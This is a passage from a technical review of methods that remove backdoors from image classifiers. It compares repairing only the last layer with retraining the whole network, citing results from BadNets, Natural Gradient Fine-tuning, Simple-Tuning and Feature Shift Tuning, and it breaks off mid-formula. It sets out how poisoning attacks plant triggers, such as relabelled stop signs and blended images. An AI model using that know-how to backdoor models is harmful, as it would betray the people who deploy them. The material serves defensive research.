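# Where a backdoor sits in a neural network: repairing the last layer versus the whole network

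## Backdoors and the two parts of a classifier

A backdoor in a neural network is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On every other input, the network behaves as its users expect. Attackers can plant backdoors because most people who use a large network download a trained model, pay someone else to train it, or gather training data from sources they cannot check. The usual test before deployment, accuracy on held-out data, does not reveal the backdoor because the held-out data contain no triggers.

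Most of the research on removing backdoors concerns image classifiers. The defender has a suspect model and usually a small set of clean images, and tries to purify the model, which means removing the backdoor while keeping the model accurate on ordinary images. Defenders disagree about which of the network's layers have to change.

### From a poisoned training image to a triggered test image

The most common way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with some of the training samples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a network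 on both the originals and the copies.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels. The shape and lettering are enough to identify an ordinary stop sign. A doctored copy has the same shape and lettering but a different label, and only the yellow square distinguishes it from an ordinary sign. The network learns to associate the shape and lettering with the stop sign label, and the added yellow square with the other label.

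The backdoored network was almost as accurate on clean images as an honestly trained one, averaging 89.3% against 90.0%, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Nearly every experiment in this field reports three quantities. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class, the label the attacker chose (speed limit, in the example). A typical set-up uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial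 Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), the target class is always "plane". Putting a trigger on 5% of the training images from other classes and relabelling them as "plane" gave an attack success rate of 99.97% and clean accuracy of 93.73%.

Two of these definitions vary between papers in ways that affect the numbers. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) computes attack success only over images that do not already belong to the target class. The formula in a survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), includes those images. With ten equally common classes, a model with no backdoor would score about 10% on the survey's formula, because it correctly classifies images from the target class, and close to zero on the narrower one. A rate of 2% or 3% after a repair therefore makes sense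 only under the narrower definition.

The poisoning rate can be misleading in a similar way. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) give the share of the *target class* that they altered. In one experiment on handwritten digits, they altered 30% of the images of the digit 3, which is about 3% of the training set.

### The attacks that recur

Six attacks turn up again and again in the experiments on purification:

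- BadNets: the attacker pastes a fixed patch, such as a small white square in a corner, over part of the image and changes the label to the target class.
- Blended: the attacker mixes a whole second image $k$ faintly into the original $x$, giving $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$ with a small $\alpha$, and changes the label. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, who introduced it, used a Hello Kitty picture and a pattern of random noise.
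- SSBA: an encoder network hides a short string in each image as invisible noise that differs from image to image, and the attacker changes the label. It comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*.
- WaNet: the trigger is a slight, smooth warping of the whole image, which Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, combine with a changed label and a modified training procedure.
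- SIG: the attacker adds a faint sine-wave pattern to some images of the target class and leaves their labels alone. This is the attack of Barni and colleagues.
- Label-consistent: the attacker distorts images of the target class so that a classifier finds them hard to recognise, adds a trigger, and again leaves the labels alone. This is the attack of Turner and colleagues.

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) classifies WaNet as the only one of the six attacks in which the attacker controls the training process; the other five need only access to the data. Nguyen and Tran needed that control because networks trained in the ordinary way learned to recognise pixel-level artefacts of the warping, which made the backdoor easy to detect. They therefore added training images with a randomly altered warp and the *correct* label, so that only the chosen warp would trigger the backdoor.

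SIG and the label-consistent attack are harder to plant than the others, because the network can learn correctly labelled images with little reliance on the trigger. When Turner and colleagues stamped a trigger on correctly labelled images without changing them otherwise, attack success exceeded 50% for only one target class, even with 25% of the target class's images poisoned, so they distort the images first. Keeping the labels correct also means the attacker can poison only images from the target class, which on CIFAR-10 limits the poisoning rate to 10% of the training set.

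Results reported under the name SIG may not all concern the same attack. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2023) lists SIG among the attacks that change labels, but Barni and colleagues describe it as leaving labels unchanged.

### Backbone and head

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, which is every layer but the last, turns an image $x$ into a vector of numbers $h$, the features. The head is the last layer. It multiplies the features by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant for each class:

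$$z = Wh + b$$

Each row $w_i$ of $W$ belongs to one class, which gets the score $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18, a network common in these experiments, the head holds about 5,000 of roughly 11 million weights when there are ten classes.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, use this notation to write down what a backdoor requires. Adding a trigger to an image shifts its features from $h$ to $h + \delta$. For the attack to work, the target class $t$ must beat every other class $j$:

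$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot h \;+\; (w_t - w_j)\cdot \delta \;+\; (b_t - b_j) \;>\; 0$$

(Yu and colleagues require a positive margin instead of zero.) For a stop sign, with "speed limit" as the target and "stop" as the rival class, the first term is strongly negative because the sign's features give "stop" a much higher score. The attack succeeds only if the term with $\delta$ outweighs it. This requires the backbone to respond to the trigger, so that $\delta$ is not zero, and the head to convert that response into a higher score for the target class.

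Gu and colleagues observed the backbone's role in their road-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. Yu and colleagues argue that $\delta$ tends to be nearly at right angles to the features of clean images, so a head trained only on clean images would respond little to it. Poisoned training therefore has to alter the head, perhaps by lengthening the target row $w_t$ or raising the constant $b_t$. They expect the exact change to vary with the attack and the network.

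### What the repairs do to each part

The simplest repairs all continue training on clean images. They differ in which part they allow to change and where that part starts from.

| Repair | Backbone | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only tuning (linear probing) | stays fixed | changes, starting from the backdoored weights |
| Full fine-tuning | changes, starting from the backdoored weights | changes, starting from the backdoored weights |
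| Re-initialised head, then full fine-tuning | changes, starting from the backdoored weights | changes, starting from random weights |
| Re-initialised head, then backbone-only tuning | changes, starting from the backdoored weights | gets random weights, then stays fixed |

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) compares all four methods. Head-only tuning leaves $\delta$ unchanged and can only change how the head responds to it. Re-initialisation discards the rows of $W$ that the attack shaped, but the backbone still responds to the trigger until training changes that too. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it may change them little, because a backdoored model already classifies clean images well and there may be little error left to correct.

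### Three meanings of "this layer carries the backdoor"

Papers on this subject often describe a layer as carrying, encoding or containing the backdoor. The phrase can mean at least three things:

- Weight change: the poisoned samples altered this layer's weights more than any other layer's. A refined version estimates the influence of individual training samples on each layer.
- Swapping: the backdoor stops working when the defender replaces this layer with the same layer from a clean model (layer substitution).
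- Tuning: training this layer alone on clean data removes the backdoor.

A toy network shows how the backbone can detect a backdoor's trigger while the head turns it into a wrong answer. Suppose the backbone produces three features: $h_1$ is 1 for a stop sign, $h_2$ is 1 for a speed-limit sign, and $h_3$ is 1 if there is a yellow square. Each is otherwise 0. The head computes a stop score of $4h_1$ and a speed-limit score of $4h_2 + 10h_3$. A clean stop sign scores 4 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", so the network answers "stop". Adding a yellow square raises the speed-limit score to 10, so the network answers "speed limit".

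Now suppose that a clean version of this network differs in only two places. Its head has a weight of 0 on $h_3$ instead of 10, and one weight in an early layer differs by 0.5, which is just enough to keep $h_3$ at 0 when a yellow square appears. If we judge by weight change, the head carries the backdoor, since 10 is much more than 0.5. If we instead test each layer by replacing it with its clean version, both layers carry the backdoor, because either replacement disables the attack. A clean head ignores $h_3$, and a clean early layer never activates it.

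Head-only tuning on clean images never changes the weight of 10, because ordinary gradient descent adjusts each weight in the head in proportion to the feature it multiplies, and $h_3$ is 0 on every clean image. Tuning could still defeat the attack by raising the other weights until a stop sign's own score exceeds 10, but the error on clean images is already small, so those weights change slowly. In practice the backdoor survives, so the head does not carry it in the tuning sense.

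Experiments show the same kind of disagreement in real networks, which are more complicated. Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition network whose first 37 layers were trained on clean data and then frozen, so only the last layer was trained on poisoned data. With a pair of purple sunglasses as the trigger, 230 poisoned samples were still enough to create a backdoor with an attack success rate of 93.13%. The attack changed only the head's weights, but it also depended on the clean backbone, which happened to respond to sunglasses.

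Gu and colleagues instead kept the convolutional layers of a backdoored American road-sign network and retrained the head and the two layers before it from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The trigger neurons still fired. Accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a network built the same way from an American one without a backdoor dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. Some harmful effect had therefore survived the complete replacement of the final layers. It was weaker than the original backdoor, though, since making the Swedish network less accurate is not the same as steering it to a label of the attacker's choice.

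In the tuning sense, the result also depends on the training method. Karim and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor and an attack success rate of 100%. Training only the head with standard stochastic gradient descent left the rate at 98.27%. Their own method also trains only the head, but it adjusts each step to the curvature of the loss and penalises changes to weights that matter for clean data. It lowered the rate to 1.86%. Training only the backbone with stochastic gradient descent lowered it to 5.03%. Training either part alone could therefore remove most of the backdoor's effect, so a failed head-only repair is weak evidence that the backdoor lies elsewhere.

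### Three positions on what to repair

Karim and colleagues argue that retraining the head is enough if the training method suits so small a part of the network. Min and colleagues argue that the features have to change too, because at low poisoning rates the features of triggered and clean images can be too entangled for a change in the head alone to break the link between trigger and target. *Plato's Form* (2026), a defence for language models, takes a third position, that the layers that matter have to be found in each model. It looks for a boundary layer and repairs only layers above it.

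## The case for repairing only the last layer

The argument for repairing only the head starts from the fact that the head makes the final decision. Karim and colleagues reason that a backdoor would stop working if the head produced the same output with and without the shift that a trigger causes in the features, even if the backbone still detected the trigger. They conclude that the head plays a larger part than other layers in both planting and removing a backdoor.

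Training only the last layer should also save computing time, because that layer holds few of the network's weights. It should suit a defender with a few hundred clean images, because training millions of weights on so little data can make the network worse at what it already does well.

Ordinary head-only tuning usually fails. Karim and colleagues address this by changing the training method, still starting from the backdoored head. Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, instead reinitialize the head randomly and train it in the ordinary way.

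### The claim about sharp minima

Karim and colleagues motivate their method, Natural Gradient Fine-tuning, with a claim about the shape of the loss. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the loss, a measure of the model's error. Some minima are sharp, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and others are flat. Researchers usually measure sharpness using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Moving the weights a small distance $\epsilon$ from a minimum in the steepest direction raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{max}\epsilon^2$, where $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$.

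On CIFAR-10, with PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, $\lambda_{max}$ was 20.1 for a clean model and ranged from 564.2 to 715.5 for models with four different backdoors. Karim and colleagues measured the loss on clean data in every case. They argue that a backdoored model ends in a sharper minimum because it has to fit both clean and poisoned data. They conjecture that moving the model to a flatter minimum removes the backdoor.

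Other measurements don't fit this well. Using the same network, dataset and poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues found that the loss on clean images was relatively flat around most backdoored models. In an earlier version of their benchmark, they also measured triggered images and found the loss even flatter than on clean ones for several attacks, including SIG, though they suggested a reason why the loss might be sharp for BadNets.

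A backdoor can also exist without the sharpness. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker edits the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data, and the resulting models have Hessian values up to 77 times smaller than those of poisoned models. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) covers logistic regression, a single-layer model much like a head on its own, trained on handwritten digits. Poisoning raised this model's largest eigenvalue only marginally, although the loss became much more sharply curved with respect to the *input*.

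So the sharpness claim looks doubtful as a general account of backdoors. The repair method can still work, because none of its steps depends on the claim.

### Natural Gradient Fine-tuning, step by step

The method trains the head on clean images and departs from ordinary training in the loss and in the update. Both changes use the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to its weights. Let $\theta$ be the head's weights, and let $p(y|x,\theta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ of a clean image $x$. The matrix is an average over $n$ clean images:

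$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log p(y_j|x_j,\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(y_j|x_j,\theta)\big)^T$$

Each number on its diagonal corresponds to one weight and is large if small changes in that weight strongly affect the model's predictions for clean images.

Karim and colleagues put the diagonal into a penalty. If $\bar\theta$ stands for the weights of the original backdoored head, they minimise

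$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_i F(\bar\theta)_{ii}\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on clean images and $\eta$, which they set to 0.1, controls the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight that clean predictions depend on is expensive, and changing one that they barely use is almost free. Since only clean images enter $F$, weights that serve mainly the trigger should be cheap to change.

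The update rule uses the whole matrix, with $\alpha$ as the learning rate:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_p$$

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same update rule without $F^{-1}$. An SGD step follows the direction that lowers the loss most for a given change in the *weights*, whereas a natural-gradient step does so for a given change in the model's *predictions*. The natural-gradient step therefore moves further in directions where the weights can change a lot with little effect on predictions on clean inputs.

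For example, suppose a loss has two weights that should both shrink to 0, with a curvature of 1 along weight $a$ and 0.001 along weight $b$. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent shrinks $a$ by 10% per step and $b$ by 0.01%. After 1,000 steps, $a$ is almost 0, while $b$ is still at 90% of its original value. If we divide each step by the curvature, both weights shrink by 10% per step, and both fall below 1% of their original values after 50 steps.

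This may be how the method removes a backdoor. Yu and colleagues argue that a trigger shifts features nearly at right angles to the features of clean images. If so, the head's response to the trigger depends largely on directions like $b$, which SGD hardly changes. The natural gradient can change them only if the shift is not exactly at right angles, so that clean images activate the trigger's features at least a little. In the toy network, clean images gave the yellow-square weight a gradient of 0, and rescaling a gradient of 0 changes nothing.

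On CIFAR-10, the whole procedure runs as follows:

1. Set aside 500 clean images, which is 1% of the training set, and freeze the backbone.
2. Compute $F$ at the backdoored head's weights and store its diagonal for the penalty.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient, recompute $F$ at the current weights, and take a natural-gradient step.
4. Repeat step 3 for 100 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.01 and reducing it every 40 epochs.

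The main reason for working on one layer is the difficulty of inverting $F$ for the whole network. For the 5,120 weights of the CIFAR-10 head, $F$ has about 26 million entries and takes up about 100 megabytes, which a graphics card can handle easily. For all 11 million weights, it would have more than $10^{14}$ entries and take up about 500 terabytes.

The published description of the method has two gaps. With 500 images, $F$ is an average of 500 matrices of rank one, so its rank is at most 500, and a 5,120-by-5,120 matrix of that rank has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal, but the update rule omits this, and the size of the constant would affect how far the weights move in the directions that matter most. Karim and colleagues also apply the method to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The head there has 2.048 million weights, so the full matrix would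 take up about 17 terabytes, and they do not explain how they inverted or approximated it.

### Training the head, the backbone or everything

The central experiment compares different choices of what to train on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and about 1% clean data. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Besides BadNets and Blended, it includes two attacks with optimised triggers: Trojan, where the attacker computes a trigger that strongly excites chosen neurons, and Dynamic, where the trigger differs from image to image. Training lasted 100 epochs except in the row marked 2,500.

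| Part trained | Method | BadNets | Blended | Trojan | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Head | SGD | 98.27 | 97.29 | 96.25 | 93.58 |
| Head, 2,500 epochs | SGD | 82.34 | 7.13 | 86.18 | 57.13 |
| Head | natural gradient | 1.86 | 0.38 | 2.64 | 1.17 |
| Backbone | SGD | 5.03 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 5.11 |
| All layers | SGD | 4.87 | 4.77 | 3.78 | 4.73 |
| All layers | natural gradient | 1.47 | 0.42 | 2.05 | 1.06 |

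The best evidence for repairing only the last layer comes from the two natural-gradient rows. Once the training method worked, repairing the entire backbone as well lowered attack success by less than one percentage point, and not at all for the Blended attack.

The penalty is meant to protect clean accuracy and contributes little to removing the backdoor. Without it, BadNets succeeded 1.91% of the time, about the same as with it. The removal comes mainly from the natural gradient, which other common optimisers did not match. When Karim and colleagues trained the head with AdaGrad, RMSProp or Adam, BadNets still succeeded more than 96% of the time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which is designed to find flat minima, left the rate at 91.08% when applied only to the head, but lowered it to 3.91% when applied to every layer.

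Head-only natural-gradient training brought the attack success rate below 8% for 12 of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10. The exception was the composite attack, which still succeeded 24.60% of the time. Its trigger is a mixture of ordinary features from existing classes, and the head cannot simply learn to ignore those features because it needs them to classify ordinary images. Natural-gradient training of all layers, including the backbone, lowered the rate only to 19.86%, and full fine-tuning with SGD left it at 27.80%.

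The results also held up with less clean data and more poisoned data. With 50 clean images instead of 500, the BadNets attack succeeded 6.91% of the time. With 500 clean images but half the training set poisoned, it succeeded 4.53% of the time. On ImageNet, with 5% poisoning, the rate was 4.61%, compared with 5.91% after fine-tuning the whole network. These tests do not cover the low poisoning rates that careful attackers prefer, which matter a great deal to the case for repairing the whole network.

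Head-only training was faster, but not in proportion to how few weights it updates. On CIFAR-10, it took 38.3 seconds, compared with 78.1 for full fine-tuning with SGD and 173.2 for natural-gradient training of all layers. On ImageNet, it took 28 minutes, compared with 46 for full fine-tuning. The speedup was probably limited because each image still has to pass through the frozen backbone to reach the head.

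### Sufficient, but not shown to be the most important

The experiment supports Karim and colleagues' claim that changing the head can be enough, but not their claim that the head is more important than other layers. Training only the backbone with SGD also worked, although it left the backdoored head unchanged. If the success of head-only training shows that the head is key, then by the same reasoning the backbone is key too. Under SGD, the comparison favours the backbone, since training only the head did almost nothing.

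Ranking the layers would require training each one in the same way. Karim and colleagues did not train the backbone alone with the natural gradient, and they did not train any single backbone layer alone with any method. It is quite possible that training one convolutional layer in the middle of the network would work as well as training the head.

Even so, it helps a defender to know that repairing the last layer is enough. Someone with a suspect model wants to remove the backdoor and may not care which layer was most responsible for it.

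### Why ordinary training of the head is so slow

Karim and colleagues think that SGD fails on the head because it gets stuck in bad local minima, which they expect to be more common in small networks than in large ones. This cannot be literally correct. With the backbone frozen, the features of each clean image are fixed, so the cross-entropy loss of a single linear layer is a convex function of its weights. The penalty is convex too, so the total loss is convex, and any local minimum of a convex function is also a global one.

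Slow progress is a better explanation, because an optimiser trapped in a bad minimum would not have kept improving over the 2,500-epoch run. With 25 times as much training, attack success fell for all four attacks in the table, most of all for Blended. It fell to 0.26% for SIG and 13.84% for the label-consistent attack. But attack success for BadNets and Trojan was still above 80% after 15 minutes of training, so training longer is not a practical substitute for the natural gradient.

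The training method also matters because the head receives 512 features and the defender has only 500 clean images. A linear layer with at least as many features as images can normally fit all the images perfectly, in many different ways. Some of the resulting heads respond to the trigger and others do not. Both kinds fit the clean images equally well, so which one training produces depends on the starting weights and the path the optimiser takes from there.

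### The 2024 successor trains every layer

A year later, most of the same researchers published a related method that does not single out the head. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, train the whole network with ordinary gradient steps, and put the sharpness claim directly into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \eta_F\,\mathrm{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2}\sum_i F(\bar\theta)_{ii}(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

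The last term is the 2023 penalty, now applied to every layer. The new middle term is the sum of the diagonal of $F$, which approximates the total curvature of the loss, so minimising it should move the model towards a flatter minimum. Karim and colleagues don't use the natural gradient here because inverting $F$ takes a lot of computation.

Their faster variant saves time by training fewer numbers in each layer rather than by freezing the backbone. It splits each layer's weight matrix into a product $U\Sigma V^T$ (a singular value decomposition), freezes $U$ and $V$, and trains only the diagonal of $\Sigma$. A convolutional layer with 819,200 weights has only 256 numbers to train. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, this variant left an attack success rate of 1.86%, against 1.72% when they trained all the weights. Without the curvature term, the rate was 5.54%.

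The successor does not test the 2023 claim about the head, because its comparison of variants has no head-only version. It does weaken the argument that repairing only the head saves time. The fast variant took 20.8 seconds, plus about 4 for the decomposition, while head-only training took 38.3 seconds on the same model of graphics card. But the successor ran for 50 epochs instead of 100, so the time per epoch was similar. Evidently, a defender can adjust every layer in about the same time as the head alone by restricting how each layer may change.

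The 2024 paper also supports the sharpness claim with a theorem that the loss of a backdoored model can curve more steeply than that of a clean one. The proof relies on an informal argument that a few weights are unusually sensitive to the trigger. The theorem also bounds the curvature over a whole set of possible weights, so a higher bound does not mean that the minimum found by training is sharper.

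Measurements of sharpness after repair also conflict. Karim and colleagues report that adversarial neuron pruning, a defence that removes suspicious neurons, reduced $\lambda_{max}$ from 573.8 to 8.42 for BadNets. Wu and colleagues found that the loss became sharper after defences, with the same pruning method among the clearest cases.

The two papers can't be counted as separate confirmations of each other, because they share results that should differ. For four attacks, the 2023 paper gives the attack success rate and two measures of sharpness after head-only training. All twelve figures reappear, to the last decimal, in the 2024 paper as results of its new method, which trains a different part of the network. Another eighteen figures, for high poisoning rates, are listed under adversarial neuron pruning in the 2023 paper and under a different defence, adversarial weight masking, in the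 2024 paper. At least one of those labels is presumably wrong. Another group therefore needs to replicate the head-only result before it can count as strong evidence.

Some defenders still prefer to freeze the backbone. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repair models that locate and label several objects in one image. They compared training only the detection head with training the whole model, then froze the backbone in all three of their detectors. This is only limited support for repairing the last layer alone. A detection head usually has several layers, some of which predict where an object is, and they train it on images altered to imitate a trigger's effect as well as on clean ones.

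### Starting again from a random head

The other version of the position comes from federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the clients, which train it on their own data and send back the changes for the server to average. An attacker can join as a client and poison its own data without anyone else seeing it.

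Qin and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client put a trigger on half of its own images and took part in every tenth round of the 1,000 training rounds. Only 275 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned, or 0.55%. With ResNet-18 and standard averaging, the attack success rate on the other clients' test images was 89.2% for BadNets and 97.5% for Blended.

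Several methods that give each client a partly private model were also tested. In one of them, FedRep, all clients share the backbone but each keeps its own head. A client first trains its head with the backbone frozen, then trains the backbone with the head frozen, and sends only the backbone to the server. With FedRep, the success rate stayed below 20% for the Blended attack and below 10% for the other attacks.

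To find out which part of the network gave this protection, Qin and colleagues plotted the shared backbone's features using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a flat map and tries to keep close neighbours together. Most of the triggered images formed a single cluster, which suggests that the backbone had learned to recognise the trigger. The honest clients' heads had never been trained on triggered images with the target label, so they had not learned to connect that cluster to the target class.

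This is probably the most persuasive evidence for the idea behind head-only repair, because the backbone detects the trigger but the clean heads mostly do not act on it. But FedRep is not a repair method. The honest clients trained the shared backbone along with their clean heads throughout the 1,000 rounds, so their data also shaped the features.

FedBN, another method in the same experiments, could protect a model without a private head. Only its batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between the other layers of the backbone, are private. When the clients had different mixtures of classes, FedBN brought the success rate of all four attacks on ResNet-18 below 20%. Qin and colleagues think the differences between the clients' private layers disrupted the trigger's signal. When every client had the same mixture of classes, those layers became more alike, and the protection on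 ResNet-18 disappeared. So here too, the defence could break the link between the trigger and the output either before the head or at the head.

#### Simple-Tuning

Building on FedRep, Qin and colleagues proposed Simple-Tuning, a repair that any client can apply after training has finished. The client resets the head to random weights and trains it on its own data for 10 epochs while the backbone stays frozen. Ordinary head-only tuning differs only in that it starts from the head's existing weights.

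The table gives attack success rates in percent for models that the clients had trained by standard averaging. The ConvNet is a small network with two convolutional layers.

| Network | Attack | Before repair | Ordinary head tuning | Simple-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 89.2 | 90.1 | 39.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Blended | 97.5 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| ConvNet | BadNets | 76.5 | 71.0 | 6.4 |
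| ConvNet | Blended | 76.7 | 77.1 | 13.8 |

Qin and colleagues also repaired models from Ditto, a method that gives each client a complete private model but keeps it close to the shared one. The rates after Simple-Tuning were within four percentage points of those in the table.

The toy network helps explain why a random start matters. If the defender replaces its head, the yellow-square weight goes from 10 to a small random number. Training on clean images still does not change this weight, so it stays small and the yellow square has little influence on the answer.

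With BadNets, attack success fell close to zero on the ConvNet but only to 39.3% on ResNet-18, although by the same reasoning we would expect it to be near zero on both. The new ResNet-18 head was trained without poisoned images, yet it still put more than a third of the triggered images in the target class. The backbone probably gives many triggered images features that resemble those of the target class, so even a clean head misclassifies them. No choice of starting weights can fully repair that. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not eliminate the risk, and suggest better optimisers as one way to improve the method.

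On the ConvNet, Qin and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers on each client's own data for up to 50 epochs, and the success rate of the Blended attack did not change. They suspect that each client had too little clean data, and note that fine-tuning tends to fail at low poisoning rates. Restarting the head from random weights worked better than adjusting the whole network from its backdoored weights. They did not try restarting the head and then training every layer, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether freezing the backbone helped or whether the random start alone explains the improvement.

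Earlier research on watermarks had suggested that fine-tuning would be enough to remove a backdoor. A watermark of this kind is a harmless backdoor that a model's owner plants to prove ownership. According to Qin and colleagues, full fine-tuning, ordinary head tuning and head tuning from random weights had all removed such watermarks. They attribute the difference between watermarks and attackers' backdoors to the labels. The owner had given each watermarked image a random label, whereas an attacker gives all triggered images the same one. A single rule that connects one pattern to one class may well be harder to remove than a collection of unrelated exceptions.

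None of these papers compares Simple-Tuning and Natural Gradient Fine-tuning under the same conditions. Karim and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, about 18 times the share in the federated experiments, and used one pool of clean images instead of many small private ones. The figures of 1.86% and 39.3% are therefore not enough to conclude that the natural gradient is the better repair. Zeyu Qin and Minhao Cheng, two of the researchers behind Simple-Tuning, later worked with Min and colleagues to compare head-only methods at low poisoning rates. They argue that the features have to change too.

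## The case for changing the earlier layers too

The head labels an image using only the features it receives from the backbone. If the backbone gave a stop sign with a yellow square the same features as an ordinary speed-limit sign, any head would give both images the same label. The better a new head recognised speed-limit signs, the more reliably it would mislabel the stop sign. Min and colleagues believe that something close to this happens when an attacker poisons only a small share of the training data. In that case, the defender has to change the backbone so that it produces different features for the two images.

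In the original toy network, the yellow square had its own feature, $h_3$, which a clean head could ignore. Suppose the square instead switched off $h_1$, the stop-sign feature, and switched on $h_2$, the speed-limit feature. Even a head trained only on clean images would then output "speed limit". According to a similar account in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the trigger moves inputs into a region of the feature space that belongs to the target class, and the model may still move inputs in the same direction after a repair.

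### Tuning at falling poisoning rates

Min and colleagues tested head-only tuning and full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, against the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent attacks. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training set, but did not use the 20% rate for the label-consistent attack. They tried three learning rates for each method and focused on results with clean accuracy of about 92%, because a defender can always remove a backdoor by ruining the model's accuracy.

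At 10% and above, both methods worked, but head-only tuning worked better. It brought attack success below 5% for every attack and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. At 5% and below, both methods failed against BadNets, Blended and SSBA. The label-consistent attack could still be removed at 5% but not at 1%. Min and colleagues found the same pattern with two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

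The success of head-only tuning at a 10% poisoning rate seems to contradict Karim and colleagues, who found that ordinary training of the head barely weakened a BadNets backdoor at that rate. The learning rate may explain much of the difference. Min and colleagues trained the head at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, while Karim and colleagues started their own method at 0.01. If they used a similar learning rate for ordinary training, each step would have been 30 to 70 times smaller for the same gradient. This fits the view that ordinary head-only training works slowly rather than getting stuck. A defender with a heavily poisoned model may therefore need only a larger learning rate.

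At low poisoning rates, Min and colleagues added two variants that start from a randomly initialized head. FT-init trains every layer, while FE-tuning keeps the head fixed and trains only the backbone. The table shows attack success rates in percent at 1% poisoning, and the last row gives averages across the 1% and 0.5% poisoning rates.

| Attack | No repair | Head-only tuning | Full fine-tuning | FT-init | FE-tuning |
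|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 99.83 | 16.72 | 3.18 |
| Blended | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 | 61.23 | 8.50 |
| SSBA | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 | 21.04 | 5.58 |
| Label-consistent | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 | 89.86 | 64.97 |
| Average, both rates | 89.94 | 90.91 | 74.36 | 52.60 | 15.11 |

Tuning only the head had no effect on the backdoors. Full fine-tuning left most of them working even though it could change the earlier layers, so a repair method has to force those layers to change.

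Freezing a random head forces the backbone to change. The error on clean images is large at first because the backdoored backbone produces features that fit the old head, not the random one. In FT-init, the head can reduce that error quickly by adapting to the existing features, which leaves little error to drive changes in the backbone. In FE-tuning, the head can't adapt, so the backbone's features have to change to fit weights that are unrelated to the attack. Min and colleagues infer from the results that this change in the features removes the backdoor.

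They had first tried training the backbone under the old, backdoored head, and found that the features changed too little. Karim and colleagues had removed most of a BadNets backdoor this way, but with 10% of the training data poisoned. Keeping the old head may work well enough only when the attacker has poisoned a lot of data.

FE-tuning has weaknesses too. It cost almost three points of clean accuracy, and it left the label-consistent attack at 64.97%.

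### How Feature Shift Tuning works

Min and colleagues wanted a method that moves the features as FE-tuning does but lets the head learn. Their answer, Feature Shift Tuning (FST), gives the head random weights, trains all the layers, and penalises the new head for resembling the old one. With $W$ as the head's current weights, $W^{ori}$ as its original backdoored weights, and $\phi$ as the backbone's weights, the problem is

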